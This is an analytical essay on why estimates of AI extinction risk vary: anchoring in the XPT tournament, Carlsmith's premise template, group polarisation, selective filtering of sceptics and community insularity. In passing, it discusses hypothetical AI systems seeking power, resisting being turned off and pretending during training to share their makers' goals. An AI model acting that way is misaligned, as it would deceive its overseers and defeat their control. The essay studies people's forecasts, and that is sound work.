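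Repeated citation gave a single survey a great deal of influence. AI Impacts lists ten places that cited it, five of them in the New York Times and others in Bloomberg, Vox, Politico and The Economist. Someone who saw the survey's result in three of these might have thought that three separate sources agreed.

### The list that tournament participants read

The XPT's briefing material on AI risk also provided participants with earlier published forecasts and survey results of 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The AI experts later gave a median forecast of 3% for extinction by 2100.

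An Effective Altruism Forum user doubted that this was a coincidence, since four of the seven figures were exactly 5%, and suggested that the experts had been reluctant to move far from the anchor. Superforecasters may have been less influenced by it, and may also have noticed that most of the estimates came from the effective altruism community and could share a bias.

Two participants thought the published figures had influenced others. One, whose own estimate for AI extinction was 22%, suspected that many people had taken Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's estimate as the "doomer" opinion and hadn't wanted to look even crazier by going higher. Another recalled that some people in their group had used Carlsmith's steps with their own numbers, and put the share at about an eighth without checking their notes. These are impressions of other people's reasoning, so they make anchoring plausible but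 don't show how common it was.

If the first participant is right, the list lowered some of the highest estimates. An anchor of 5% would lower an estimate of 22% and raise one of 0.5%, so it would tend to bring the experts' and superforecasters' estimates closer together. If one person would say 20% without the list and another 0.2%, and both move a third of the way towards 5% (in log-odds), they end up at about 13% and 0.6%. The ratio between their estimates falls from 100 to about 22. A shared list can explain a gap between two groups only if one group follows it much more closely than the other.

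The superforecasters didn't follow the list of published figures closely. Their median estimate was 0.38%, less than a tenth of the most common figure on the list. This is good evidence that the list didn't determine people's answers, but the superforecasters might have gone even lower without it. Everyone had access to the list, so there is no comparison group. The organisers would have had to withhold it from some forecasters at random to measure its effect.

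Another reply is that the experts had already formed their views. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking in a personal capacity about how question wording affects answers, said that most of the experts had thought about these topics before and so were less easily swayed. Someone else suggested that the tournament's experts resembled the people in the earlier surveys and so gave similar answers. Both points make it less likely that the list itself produced the 3%. The same figures could still have influenced the experts earlier, since Ord's had been public for two years by then and Carlsmith's for one.

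People also say 5% without having read the published estimates. In a later AI Impacts survey, from 2023, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. Few of them can have taken it from Ord or Carlsmith. People may choose 5% for something unlikely that they don't want to dismiss, at least when the question asks for a percentage and not for odds. If so, repeated answers of 5% are weak evidence of anchoring and weak evidence that the risk is really 5%.

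The figures that circulate now are higher. In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios listed his estimate alongside Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and the 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The lowest figure in that group is 10%, and the list shown to XPT participants had nothing higher than that. If anchors much affect these estimates, people who form their first estimate today should give higher figures than people who did so in 2022, even if they judge the evidence in the same way.

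### One template, many totals

Carlsmith's report is a better test of anchoring, because many people answered his questions after reading his answers. Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to comment on the draft and give their own probabilities for the six premises, and twelve agreed to make their reviews public. In 2023 Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked 21 superforecasters the same questions.

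| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' median | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
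| Overall | 5% | about 3% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The reviewers' totals differ by a factor of almost four million. Nate Soares gave more than 77%, Daniel Kokotajlo 65% and Eli Lifland 30%. Ben Garfinkel gave 0.4% and the philosopher David Thorstad 0.00002%. Only two of the twelve totals are between 2.5% and 10%. The reviewers matched Carlsmith's input probabilities exactly in only nine of about 65 answers, and four of those were the 80% for incentives, a number that people might well choose without seeing his.

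This is strong evidence against the idea that people who work on these questions can't depart from a published figure. It is weaker evidence about people who have thought about AI risk only briefly. The reviewers were writing detailed criticism, and Open Philanthropy may have chosen some of them because they were likely to disagree. Their medians for the separate premises are also fairly close to Carlsmith's, so he may have mildly influenced them in a way that the wide range hides.

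Thorstad clearly worked out his own view, whether or not he is right. In his review, he gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1% and wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues at length that none of the leading defences establishes this claim in a form strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. Kokotajlo, at the other extreme, listed a minimal amount of deference to pessimists among his reasons, so his 65% partly reflects their views.

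Shah filled in the template before looking at Carlsmith's probabilities and got 3%, then decided that he had set one premise too low and that the total should be about 4%. Carlsmith's numbers can't have anchored him, yet his total was within a couple of points of Carlsmith's. The two may have agreed about the evidence or learned about it from the same people, but using the same template may also have brought their totals closer together.

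Multiplying six probabilities gives a small number unless nearly all of them are high. Someone who is unsure about every premise and gives each one 60% gets a total of 4.7%, almost the same as Carlsmith's estimate. With 50% on each, the total is 1.6%, and with 70% it is 12%. A total of 50% requires an average of about 89% per premise. For this reason, one XPT participant suspected that the template tends to produce figures around 5% whatever people believe.

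Soares made a related objection, which people in this debate call the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters estimating the fifth premise should imagine a world where the first four are true and things are therefore already going badly. If they don't fully do this, their later probabilities will be too low. They may also avoid numbers like 95% and forget routes to catastrophe that bypass one of the steps. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that the framing could bias Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers in the same direction. Lifland would have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Under that framing, safety requires several things to go right.

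Kokotajlo's numbers illustrate the problem. His six answers multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall.

There are still good reasons to use such steps. A commenter with forecasting experience pointed out that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that asking what else would have to be true often corrects this. Carlsmith thought that leaving out the steps could hide how many things an argument depends on. He added an appendix with fewer premises, some of them reversed, so that readers could check whether the format was affecting their answers. The template may correct one bias or introduce another, but in either case the effect is common to everyone who uses it.

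### Where the superforecasters departed from Carlsmith

In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that the superforecasters first wrote reviews and gave probabilities on their own. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add forecasts. The figures in the table are the medians of everyone's last forecast after a final round of updates in May 2023. Because these are a team's answers, they can't count as 21 separate opinions.

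The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises of Carlsmith's argument multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it quite likely that people would have the ability and strong incentives to build systems that are hard to make safe, but very unlikely that such systems would permanently disempower humanity. They would be unlikely to produce this pattern by making only small adjustments to Carlsmith's answers.

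Part of the difference is about ethics rather than forecasting. The last premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. If the superforecasters had given it 95%, as he did, instead of 40%, the product of their six medians would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% was five times the product of their median answers, 0.2%. The gap is partly arithmetic, since the median of people's totals needn't equal the product of their median answers. We would also expect a gap if the template pushes estimates down, or if the 5% in the report pulled the superforecasters' overall answers up. When a differently worded question asked them to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The longer period accounts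 for some of that increase, but their low estimates evidently depend on the question too.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' estimates. He hadn't found the written arguments very persuasive, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. But he accepted that he couldn't ignore the result, because higher numbers would have made him more confident in his view.

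## A one-sided supply of arguments and the cost of dissent

Even someone who defers to nobody and has never seen a published p(doom) needs a source of arguments. If most people who write at length about AI risk are worried about it, careful readers will all find more good arguments for worry than against it, and their estimates will rise together.

### How discussion moves a group

In 1961 James Stoner, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had on their own. In one of his questions, an engineer with a secure job could move to a new company that paid better but might fail. Participants said how likely the company had to be to survive before he should take the job. Later experimenters found that groups became more cautious on some other questions. In general, discussion pushed people further in the direction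 they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation.

People might shift to keep up with the rest of the group, or because they hear new arguments, most of which favour the side the group already leaned towards. The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tried to separate these explanations in the 1970s. In one experiment, participants who learned what others had chosen and then wrote down arguments about the same question shifted. Participants who learned the choices but had to write about a different question, which kept them from thinking about the reasons behind those choices, did not shift. Neither did those who wrote about the question without knowing what others had chosen. Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that other people's choices have an effect mainly because they lead people to search for reasons.

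On their account, each question has a pool of arguments that people in a culture might think of, and each member of a group knows a different part of it. Suppose five people start with a p(doom) of 1%, and each argument for danger doubles the odds while each argument against halves them. Together they know six arguments for danger and two against, but each person knows only two for and one against, so each says 2%. After they share all their arguments, they all say 14%. Nobody has copied an estimate or counted an argument twice. If those eight arguments are the only good ones, 14% is correct. But if there are four more good arguments against danger that nobody in the group has thought of, the correct answer is still 1%.

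In 1986, Daniel Isenberg reviewed 21 articles on group polarisation and found that comparison with others and new arguments both contribute to it, with arguments usually having the larger effect. Most of these experiments used small questions and brief discussions, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of years of reading about AI.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) tested this more directly. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, asked about 3,000 readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth dates. Four were about the danger from AI, and the fifth, for comparison, was about whether we live in a simulation. Readers' concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the increase remained a month later. The four AI essays did about equally well, and all did better than the fifth.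 One reader pointed out that some may have reported more concern just to be polite to a blogger they liked. Even so, the result suggests that a single essay moves people slightly. Someone who joins the community will read many more, though the later ones will repeat much of what the earlier ones said.

### Why people who reject an argument disappear

The available arguments can become one-sided without anyone hiding anything. The economist Philip Trammell published an explanation of this in 2019, titled *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, and Noosphere89 (2025) reposted the core of it under the same title.

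Trammell imagines people who hear an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, or that Sikhism is true. They listen to a first round of arguments, and each person judges the strength of those arguments with some random error. People who find them weak lose interest. The others explain their remaining doubts, and a believer answers with a second round. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening are believers, because people who overrated the early arguments were more likely to stay. If randomly chosen people had been made to hear every round, most might have remained unpersuaded.

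The effect is stronger if the argument is a long chain of steps that each look plausible. Suppose 1,000 people hear a five-step argument, 80% of those who reach each step accept it, and anyone who rejects a step stops there.

| Step | People who hear it | People who accept it | People who drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
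| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

Only 328 of the 1,000 people accept the conclusion. But 80% of the 410 who heard the whole argument accept it, so a believer can truthfully say that most people who have engaged with the case agree with it. Believers can also answer each sceptic by pointing out that 80% of the people who heard the step where that sceptic dropped out reject the sceptic's objection. Each sceptic therefore looks like an outlier, although sceptics outnumber believers two to one.

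This holds whether or not the conclusion is true, and the sceptics may all have made mistakes. But nobody keeps a list of the 672 people who left, and the 80% agreement among people who know the argument well is much weaker evidence than it seems.

The blogger 1a3orn added that a weak step early in an argument protects the later steps from criticism, because the people best able to refute them have already stopped reading. He compared this to scam emails with a story so implausible that only the most gullible reply. An abrasive leader can have the same effect if critics stop reading and the leader's arguments then seem unanswerable. Noosphere89 replied that this filtering also happens in communities where everyone is honestly looking for the truth.

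Another LessWrong user objected that critics' replies are informative too. The user had been unsure about AI risk for years and became convinced partly by reading these replies, including Robin Hanson's, which seemed to miss the main points. Bad replies from capable critics are some evidence that a case is sound. They are weaker evidence if the critics spent far less time on it than the believers did, because we would then expect bad replies whether or not the case is sound.

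### Sempere's doubts

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023), Nuño Sempere recounts a conversation in which a fellow member of the forecasting team Samotsvety made much the same point. He argued that someone whose first reaction is that the risk can't be more than one in a million won't spend years as a dissident in the field. If such people had to explain themselves on the spot, he said, believers would have good answers to most of their objections, but if they had to work on those objections for years, their case might be much more competitive.

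The team member compared this to Christianity, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so a fair-minded person who reads both sides may find the defenders better prepared. He added that having better-prepared defenders doesn't make a view wrong, since defenders of evolution have collected similar answers to creationists. But "my side has better answers" is poor evidence unless both sides have put in similar effort. Sempere thinks a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has spent as much time looking for arguments that it isn't.

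Sempere also described social pressure. He felt that people around him expected him to fully accept Soares's argument that templates like Carlsmith's are biased, but he wanted to give some weight to the possibility that their low estimates are right. He also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often become more worried about AI. He suspected that leading people there treat short timelines and high risk as the rational position, which gives newcomers a social reason to be persuaded. He argued that taking people away from their usual surroundings makes them more open to unusual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

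Sempere's main example was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that ran workshops on clear thinking. He quoted a co-founder, no longer at CFAR, who wrote that the workshops had a partly hidden aim of making participants afraid of AI and perhaps recruiting them. Sempere had taken part in a related summer camp and found its methods troubling, though he noted that the camp had since separated from CFAR and tried to improve. Another forum user, who attended two CFAR workshops, in 2013 and 2018, found neither dishonest.

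The move to the Bay Area is hard to interpret without data on who moves and when their views change. People may move because they are already becoming more worried. They may also learn something there, since many of them meet researchers who work with the newest systems. One reply to Sempere was that social pressure in the wider world discourages people from worrying about AI. A machine takeover sounds like science fiction, so people may need to be around others who take it seriously before they can do so themselves. This would also lead their estimates to rise after they moved.

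Sempere called his essay a reaction to a view that he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019 and that perhaps nobody still held. He thought that probabilities of 70% or 80% for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes were probably wrong, but his own p(doom) was still about 10%. That is more than three times the median of the XPT's AI experts, and high enough to count him as a concerned expert. He also gave only a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. Four months later, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put a very similar premise at 80%. If Sempere had used their figure and changed nothing else, his p(doom) would have been about 20%. So someone can take the problem of one-sided arguments very seriously and still give an estimate far above the superforecasters' estimates.

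### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

If the filter works as Trammell described, people who know the literature on AI risk should be more worried than people who don't. Field (2025) found a pattern of this kind in a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and collected 111 responses in all. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

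Only 21% were well or fairly well acquainted with instrumental convergence, the claim about power-seeking that Thorstad disputes. Field's abstract mistakenly describes this group as those who had "heard of" it. Another 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Just 8% were familiar with coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

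The last three columns of the table show how strongly familiarity with a term correlated with agreement. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them.

| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | "Catastrophic risks are overstated" | "We can always turn off our AIs" | "Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" |
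|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

People who knew the two more specialised terms were less likely to think that the risks are overstated or that we can always turn AI off. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn it off, compared with 41% of the others.

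Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. This makes sense when the question is whether people could turn an AI off, because an expert who has never come across instrumental convergence is missing a reason to expect that a capable AI would resist.

But concern also leads people to read. People who find the danger plausible will keep reading and pick up the vocabulary, while those who find it silly will stop before they learn terms like "coherent extrapolated volition". Alexander gave this explanation for a result in his experiment, where readers who knew more about AI risk also thought it more important, with a correlation of 0.47. A third possibility is that people join the community for another reason, such as a friend or a job, and acquire both the vocabulary and the worry there.

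Field's survey can't show which explanation is right because it measured people's knowledge and beliefs at the same time. The correlations are also small; one of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who need the terms for their work and mostly denied that the risks are overstated, so they may account for much of the pattern. Overall, 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and familiarity had almost no correlation with this view.

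The survey also covered only one side's vocabulary, with no terms from the work of people who think the danger is exaggerated, so it couldn't show whether knowing their arguments makes people less worried. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that worry comes from ignorance of how these systems work, with about as much evidence as there is for the opposite claim.

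Field included a small experiment in which each respondent read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose a little, but not enough to rule out chance, and the type of passage made little difference. This counts slightly against the idea that knowledge produces concern, but only 87 people reached this stage, and five minutes of reading doesn't teach someone a literature. The 2023 AI Impacts survey also gives some evidence against the idea, since researchers who had hardly thought about the subject were no less worried than the rest.

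### A close network and its funders

A filter like Trammell's does more harm if the people who pass it then talk mostly to one another. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other in the AI safety community. It covers web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. It begins with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the same books and forums as the other members, chooses a career on that basis and ends up building language models at a technology company. At each stage, the people who advise her about AI risk also produce the arguments about it.

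Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in detail and did not compare it with others, though students who join an economics department also read set books and take career advice from economists. The study appeared in a journal issue that was critical of the AI industry, as is clear from Tech Policy Press' interview with its contributors, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The study's account of how ideas spread is useful, but it does not show how much anyone's p(doom) changes in the process.

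In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. From about 102,000 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, they identified 6,442 in one or both fields. Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. A chain of up to five collaborations linked 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

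So the separation is real, but more moderate than one might conclude from the 83% figure. About half of the authors in that network had work that used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But that figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of it comes from the general shape of the network. Ethics researchers were nearly as likely as safety researchers to stay within their own field, and the study did not compare the two fields with other neighbouring pairs.

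Not everyone on the safety side of this network is worried about extinction. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) defined safety more narrowly, as work on the misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Only 27.3% of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety met this definition. Closer contact with ethics researchers might not supply the missing arguments about extinction either. Their best-known objection is that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. This objection is about priorities, so it doesn't help anyone choose between a p(doom) of 1% and one of 10%.

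Funding probably has a larger effect on which arguments people develop. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into groups working on the risks of advanced AI since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI.) A small circle of donors with similar views pays for much of new researchers' training. Funders and researchers often live in the same few neighbourhoods, and some are friends or couples. A donor who wants to reduce a danger will naturally pay people who take it seriously, so the arguments they produce can be one-sided even if nobody distorts their conclusions.

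The community also publishes much of its work outside academic journals, whose reviewers might be hostile to it. Transformer reports that when the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers why they avoided the usual machine learning conferences, one typical answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The defence is that publishing this way is faster, since even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Blog posts get quick and detailed criticism, but mostly from people who already accept the early steps of the argument.

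Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a harsher charge in her 2019 post "The AI Timelines Scam". She described an organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. Outsiders could not check such a claim. Taylor argued that predictions of imminent AGI attract money and attention, so we should expect to hear them whether or not they are true.

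Her argument gives a reason to discount such predictions when nobody will explain them. It doesn't show that they were wrong, and AI has since advanced faster than either group in the XPT expected. Incentives can also favour reassuring claims. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there are held to a much lower standard for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

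### What members think the others believe

Disagreeing feels riskier to people who think they are alone. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a spring 2024 survey of about 375 people by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. About 125 were alignment researchers, and the rest belonged to the wider effective altruism community. Respondents gave their own views and predicted what their community would say.

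Members of the effective altruism community greatly overestimated one another's support for longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading priority. The survey asked whether they welcomed the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and whether these should be its main focus. According to Cameron Berg, one of the organisers, their answers were spread fairly evenly and leaned slightly towards disagreement. The difference between these answers and respondents' predictions of the community's views was far too large to be due to chance.

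The community's lukewarm view of longtermism may depend on the survey's wording. A reader of the results pointed to another survey that asked more directly whether our effect on the very long-term future is what matters most, and people can accept a principle and still dislike what an organisation does with it. Wording explains the gap between predicted and actual answers less easily, because respondents predicted answers to the same questions they had answered themselves. But longtermism is a different subject from p(doom), so the survey only makes it more plausible that members also overestimate how worried the others are. The evidence on that point comes from other sources, including the XPT.

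Ben Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, thought something similar had happened with AI risk. He thought people in the community had deferred too much and had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic its prominent members were. He also thought more people should have spent the years after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 criticising the classic arguments and checking whether they applied to modern machine learning. More of that criticism might have appeared if members with doubts had known how many others shared them.

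Some people have tried to find out what community members really think. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* notes that the people its organisers spoke to had very different ideas of where the community stood. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts in interviews to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others. Their answers were more divided than an outsider might have guessed.

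### How much criticism the community gets

Defenders of the community say it works unusually hard to find criticism. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best critiques of their movement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its mind about AI, and most of the six winning essays argued that AGI is further off, or less dangerous, than people in the community tend to think. One argued that interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AGI soon. Another, by the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope, disputed the idea that human evolution shows AI systems will suddenly escape their makers' control.

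Few communities pay people to argue that their main concern is exaggerated. But a prize rewards a few months of work, and the sceptic Samotsvety's members had in mind would need years. The sponsors also set the questions and choose the judges, and Ahmed and colleagues list prize competitions as one of the ways the community spreads its ideas.

Even a sincere search for objections can turn into a search for better ways to persuade. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* collects doubters' views through interviews. This is a good remedy for Trammell's problem because it recovers the reasons of people who had dropped out. But it recommends examining each objection for hints about how to communicate AI safety better, and an objection can also be a hint that the case for worry is mistaken.

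Leading figures in the community disagree in public, and their estimates vary widely, but the range leaves out the lowest ones. The Samotsvety member Sempere quotes observed that Garfinkel and Rohin Shah count as sceptics in this debate, although both regard AI as a very big deal. A newcomer who knew only the community's own arguments would find strong cases for 5% and for 95%, but hardly any for 0.1%.

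Another reply to Sempere was that people have searched so long for arguments on both sides that few can be left. Searching ten times as hard gives one side a big advantage when only ten arguments have been found, but little advantage after a thousand. Readers can also assess the known arguments themselves, regardless of who produced them. However, substantial new objections are still appearing, which makes this reply less reassuring.

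Readers can now find a good deal of writing that makes the opposing case, much of it by people who know the community's arguments well. Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, worked at an Oxford institute with close ties to effective altruism, and has criticised the movement's claims about existential risk for years on his blog and in academic papers. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, by segyges, includes a reading list of other critics, among them 1a3orn and the AI researcher Beren Millidge.

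In 2024, Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine learning researcher, raised one of the more technical objections. They attacked an argument that training could easily produce an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals. According to that argument, many different goals would give an AI a reason to behave well during training, and only a few of them are the goals its makers intended, so training is more likely to produce one of the others. Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on data they haven't seen before. Far more networks fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. Defenders replied that this counts the wrong thing and that a better version of the argument avoids the false prediction.

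In an earlier essay, Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, which is closer to the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction than to the AI experts'. They argued mainly from how neural networks learn, so their reasons give the low estimates some support that doesn't depend on the superforecasters' habits.

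## What happened when experts and superforecasters argued for four months

If concerned experts and superforecasters disagree because each group mostly hears its own arguments, their estimates should move closer together once they argue with each other. In the XPT they argued for four months, and most of the gap remained at the end. The organisers write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that they had expected deliberation and argument to change participants' minds.

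### The four stages

Each participant first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. Participants then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words.

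The first-stage forecasts are the closest the tournament has to independent impressions, because nobody had yet heard from a teammate. But they weren't fully independent, since many of the AI experts had already spent years among people who discuss these questions, and the briefing material listed earlier estimates.

The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI researcher might have spent the second stage with specialists in nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. If AI experts normally hear mostly from one another, this stage already exposed them to some outside opinions. The superforecasters heard only from other superforecasters until the third stage.

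Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. This encouraged people to write good explanations, but a team may find an argument more useful if it supports what most members already think. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

Each team also summarised its members' arguments. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, lists those about when advanced AI will arrive, some of which were appeals to other people's opinions. In favour of earlier dates, teams argued that people who have thought a lot about timelines tend to expect AI sooner. They cited Ajeya Cotra's report and Holden Karnofsky's forecasts, and Cotra and Karnofsky were both among the people forum users most often said they deferred to. Teams also cited other people's opinions in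 favour of later dates. Teammates could therefore see and challenge at least some of the deference in the tournament.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. They earned rewards based on how close these predictions were to each group's actual forecasts.

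The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. In the version Karger and colleagues described before the tournament, organisers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. If the teams can't collude, and each expects the other to work hard on the question, a team's best guess at the other's answer is its own best estimate of the truth. Forecasters also find out within days how well they did.

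The method depends on whose answers people have to predict. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that someone asked to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a complicated question might just say 50%, whatever they themselves believed. He and his colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon resolve. One group of 500 got no reward for accuracy, another earned money for it, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both did better than the group with no reward.

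This is good evidence for the method on questions where superforecasters are known to be accurate. For AI extinction, however, the method can reward an error that the whole target group shares. If a participant thinks the risk is 8% but expects most experts to repeat a familiar figure of 5%, she earns the most by predicting 5% for the experts, even if that figure is badly wrong.

The commonly quoted XPT medians don't have this problem, because they come from the separate, unrewarded question about participants' own beliefs. The predictions are still useful because they show how well participants understood what everyone else thought.

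### How far the estimates moved

Before the discussion, the AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap more than halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. In log-odds, the gap narrowed by about 18%. It would have narrowed by 20% if everyone had moved just a tenth of the way towards the other group's initial median.

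Only the experts moved towards the other side, going a little over a quarter of the way to the superforecasters' starting figure (in log-odds). This is similar to how people respond to advice in the laboratory. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found in 1997 that people typically moved 20% to 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. The superforecasters moved slightly further away from the experts, although their median should have risen if each group had persuaded the other.

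The experts may have become less worried for other reasons. Karger mentions the news at the time, when people were paying more attention to AI safety. That could also explain why both medians fell.

He also warned against relying on the statistical significance of the change. The usual test treats each forecast as independent, but the participants had been discussing their forecasts for months. If the correlation between their changes was 0.1, the 29 AI experts would count as fewer than eight independent people, and the margin of error would almost double. In 2024 The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published two reviews of the tournament's working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. The reviewers' suggestions included further statistical measures and inference.

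Dropout makes the change harder to interpret. About 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. But the final medians cover 29 of the 32 AI experts and 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they probably include the last forecasts of people who had left. If so, the experts' median didn't halve just because the most worried experts dropped out. In that case, though, some of the "final" forecasts may come from experts who never argued with a superforecaster, and the experts who stayed may have changed their forecasts by more than the median did. Karger thinks those who left tended to be people who wouldn't have changed their minds much anyway.

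### Whether the groups became more alike

A group's median can stay the same while its members move closer together. Hadshar reports how the standard deviation, which measures the spread of answers, changed during the tournament for two questions about AI timelines. One was about when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour conversation test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a classic video game. The other was about how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

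| Question | Group | People | Final median | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | −38% |
| Date of advanced AI | AI experts | 9 | 2046 | +35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | 27–32 | 20.5% by 2050 | −42% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | AI experts | 5 | 46% by 2050 | +207% |

The superforecasters' estimates converged, like those of the students in Zurich who saw one another's answers. If the concerned experts were the group whose members copied one another, we might have expected their estimates to converge instead. The superforecasters may have influenced one another, but they may also have shared useful facts or cleared up misunderstandings about the questions. We can't tell from the changes in spread why their estimates converged.

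The expert figures are far too uncertain to show that the experts resisted influence. The standard deviation of their answers to the Bostrom question roughly tripled, but one person can cause that in a small group. It would happen, for example, if five experts answered 40%, 44%, 46%, 48% and 52%, and the last one then moved to 75%. For the other question, two random samples of nine people from the same normally distributed population would about four times in ten differ in spread by at least as much as the experts' answers did.

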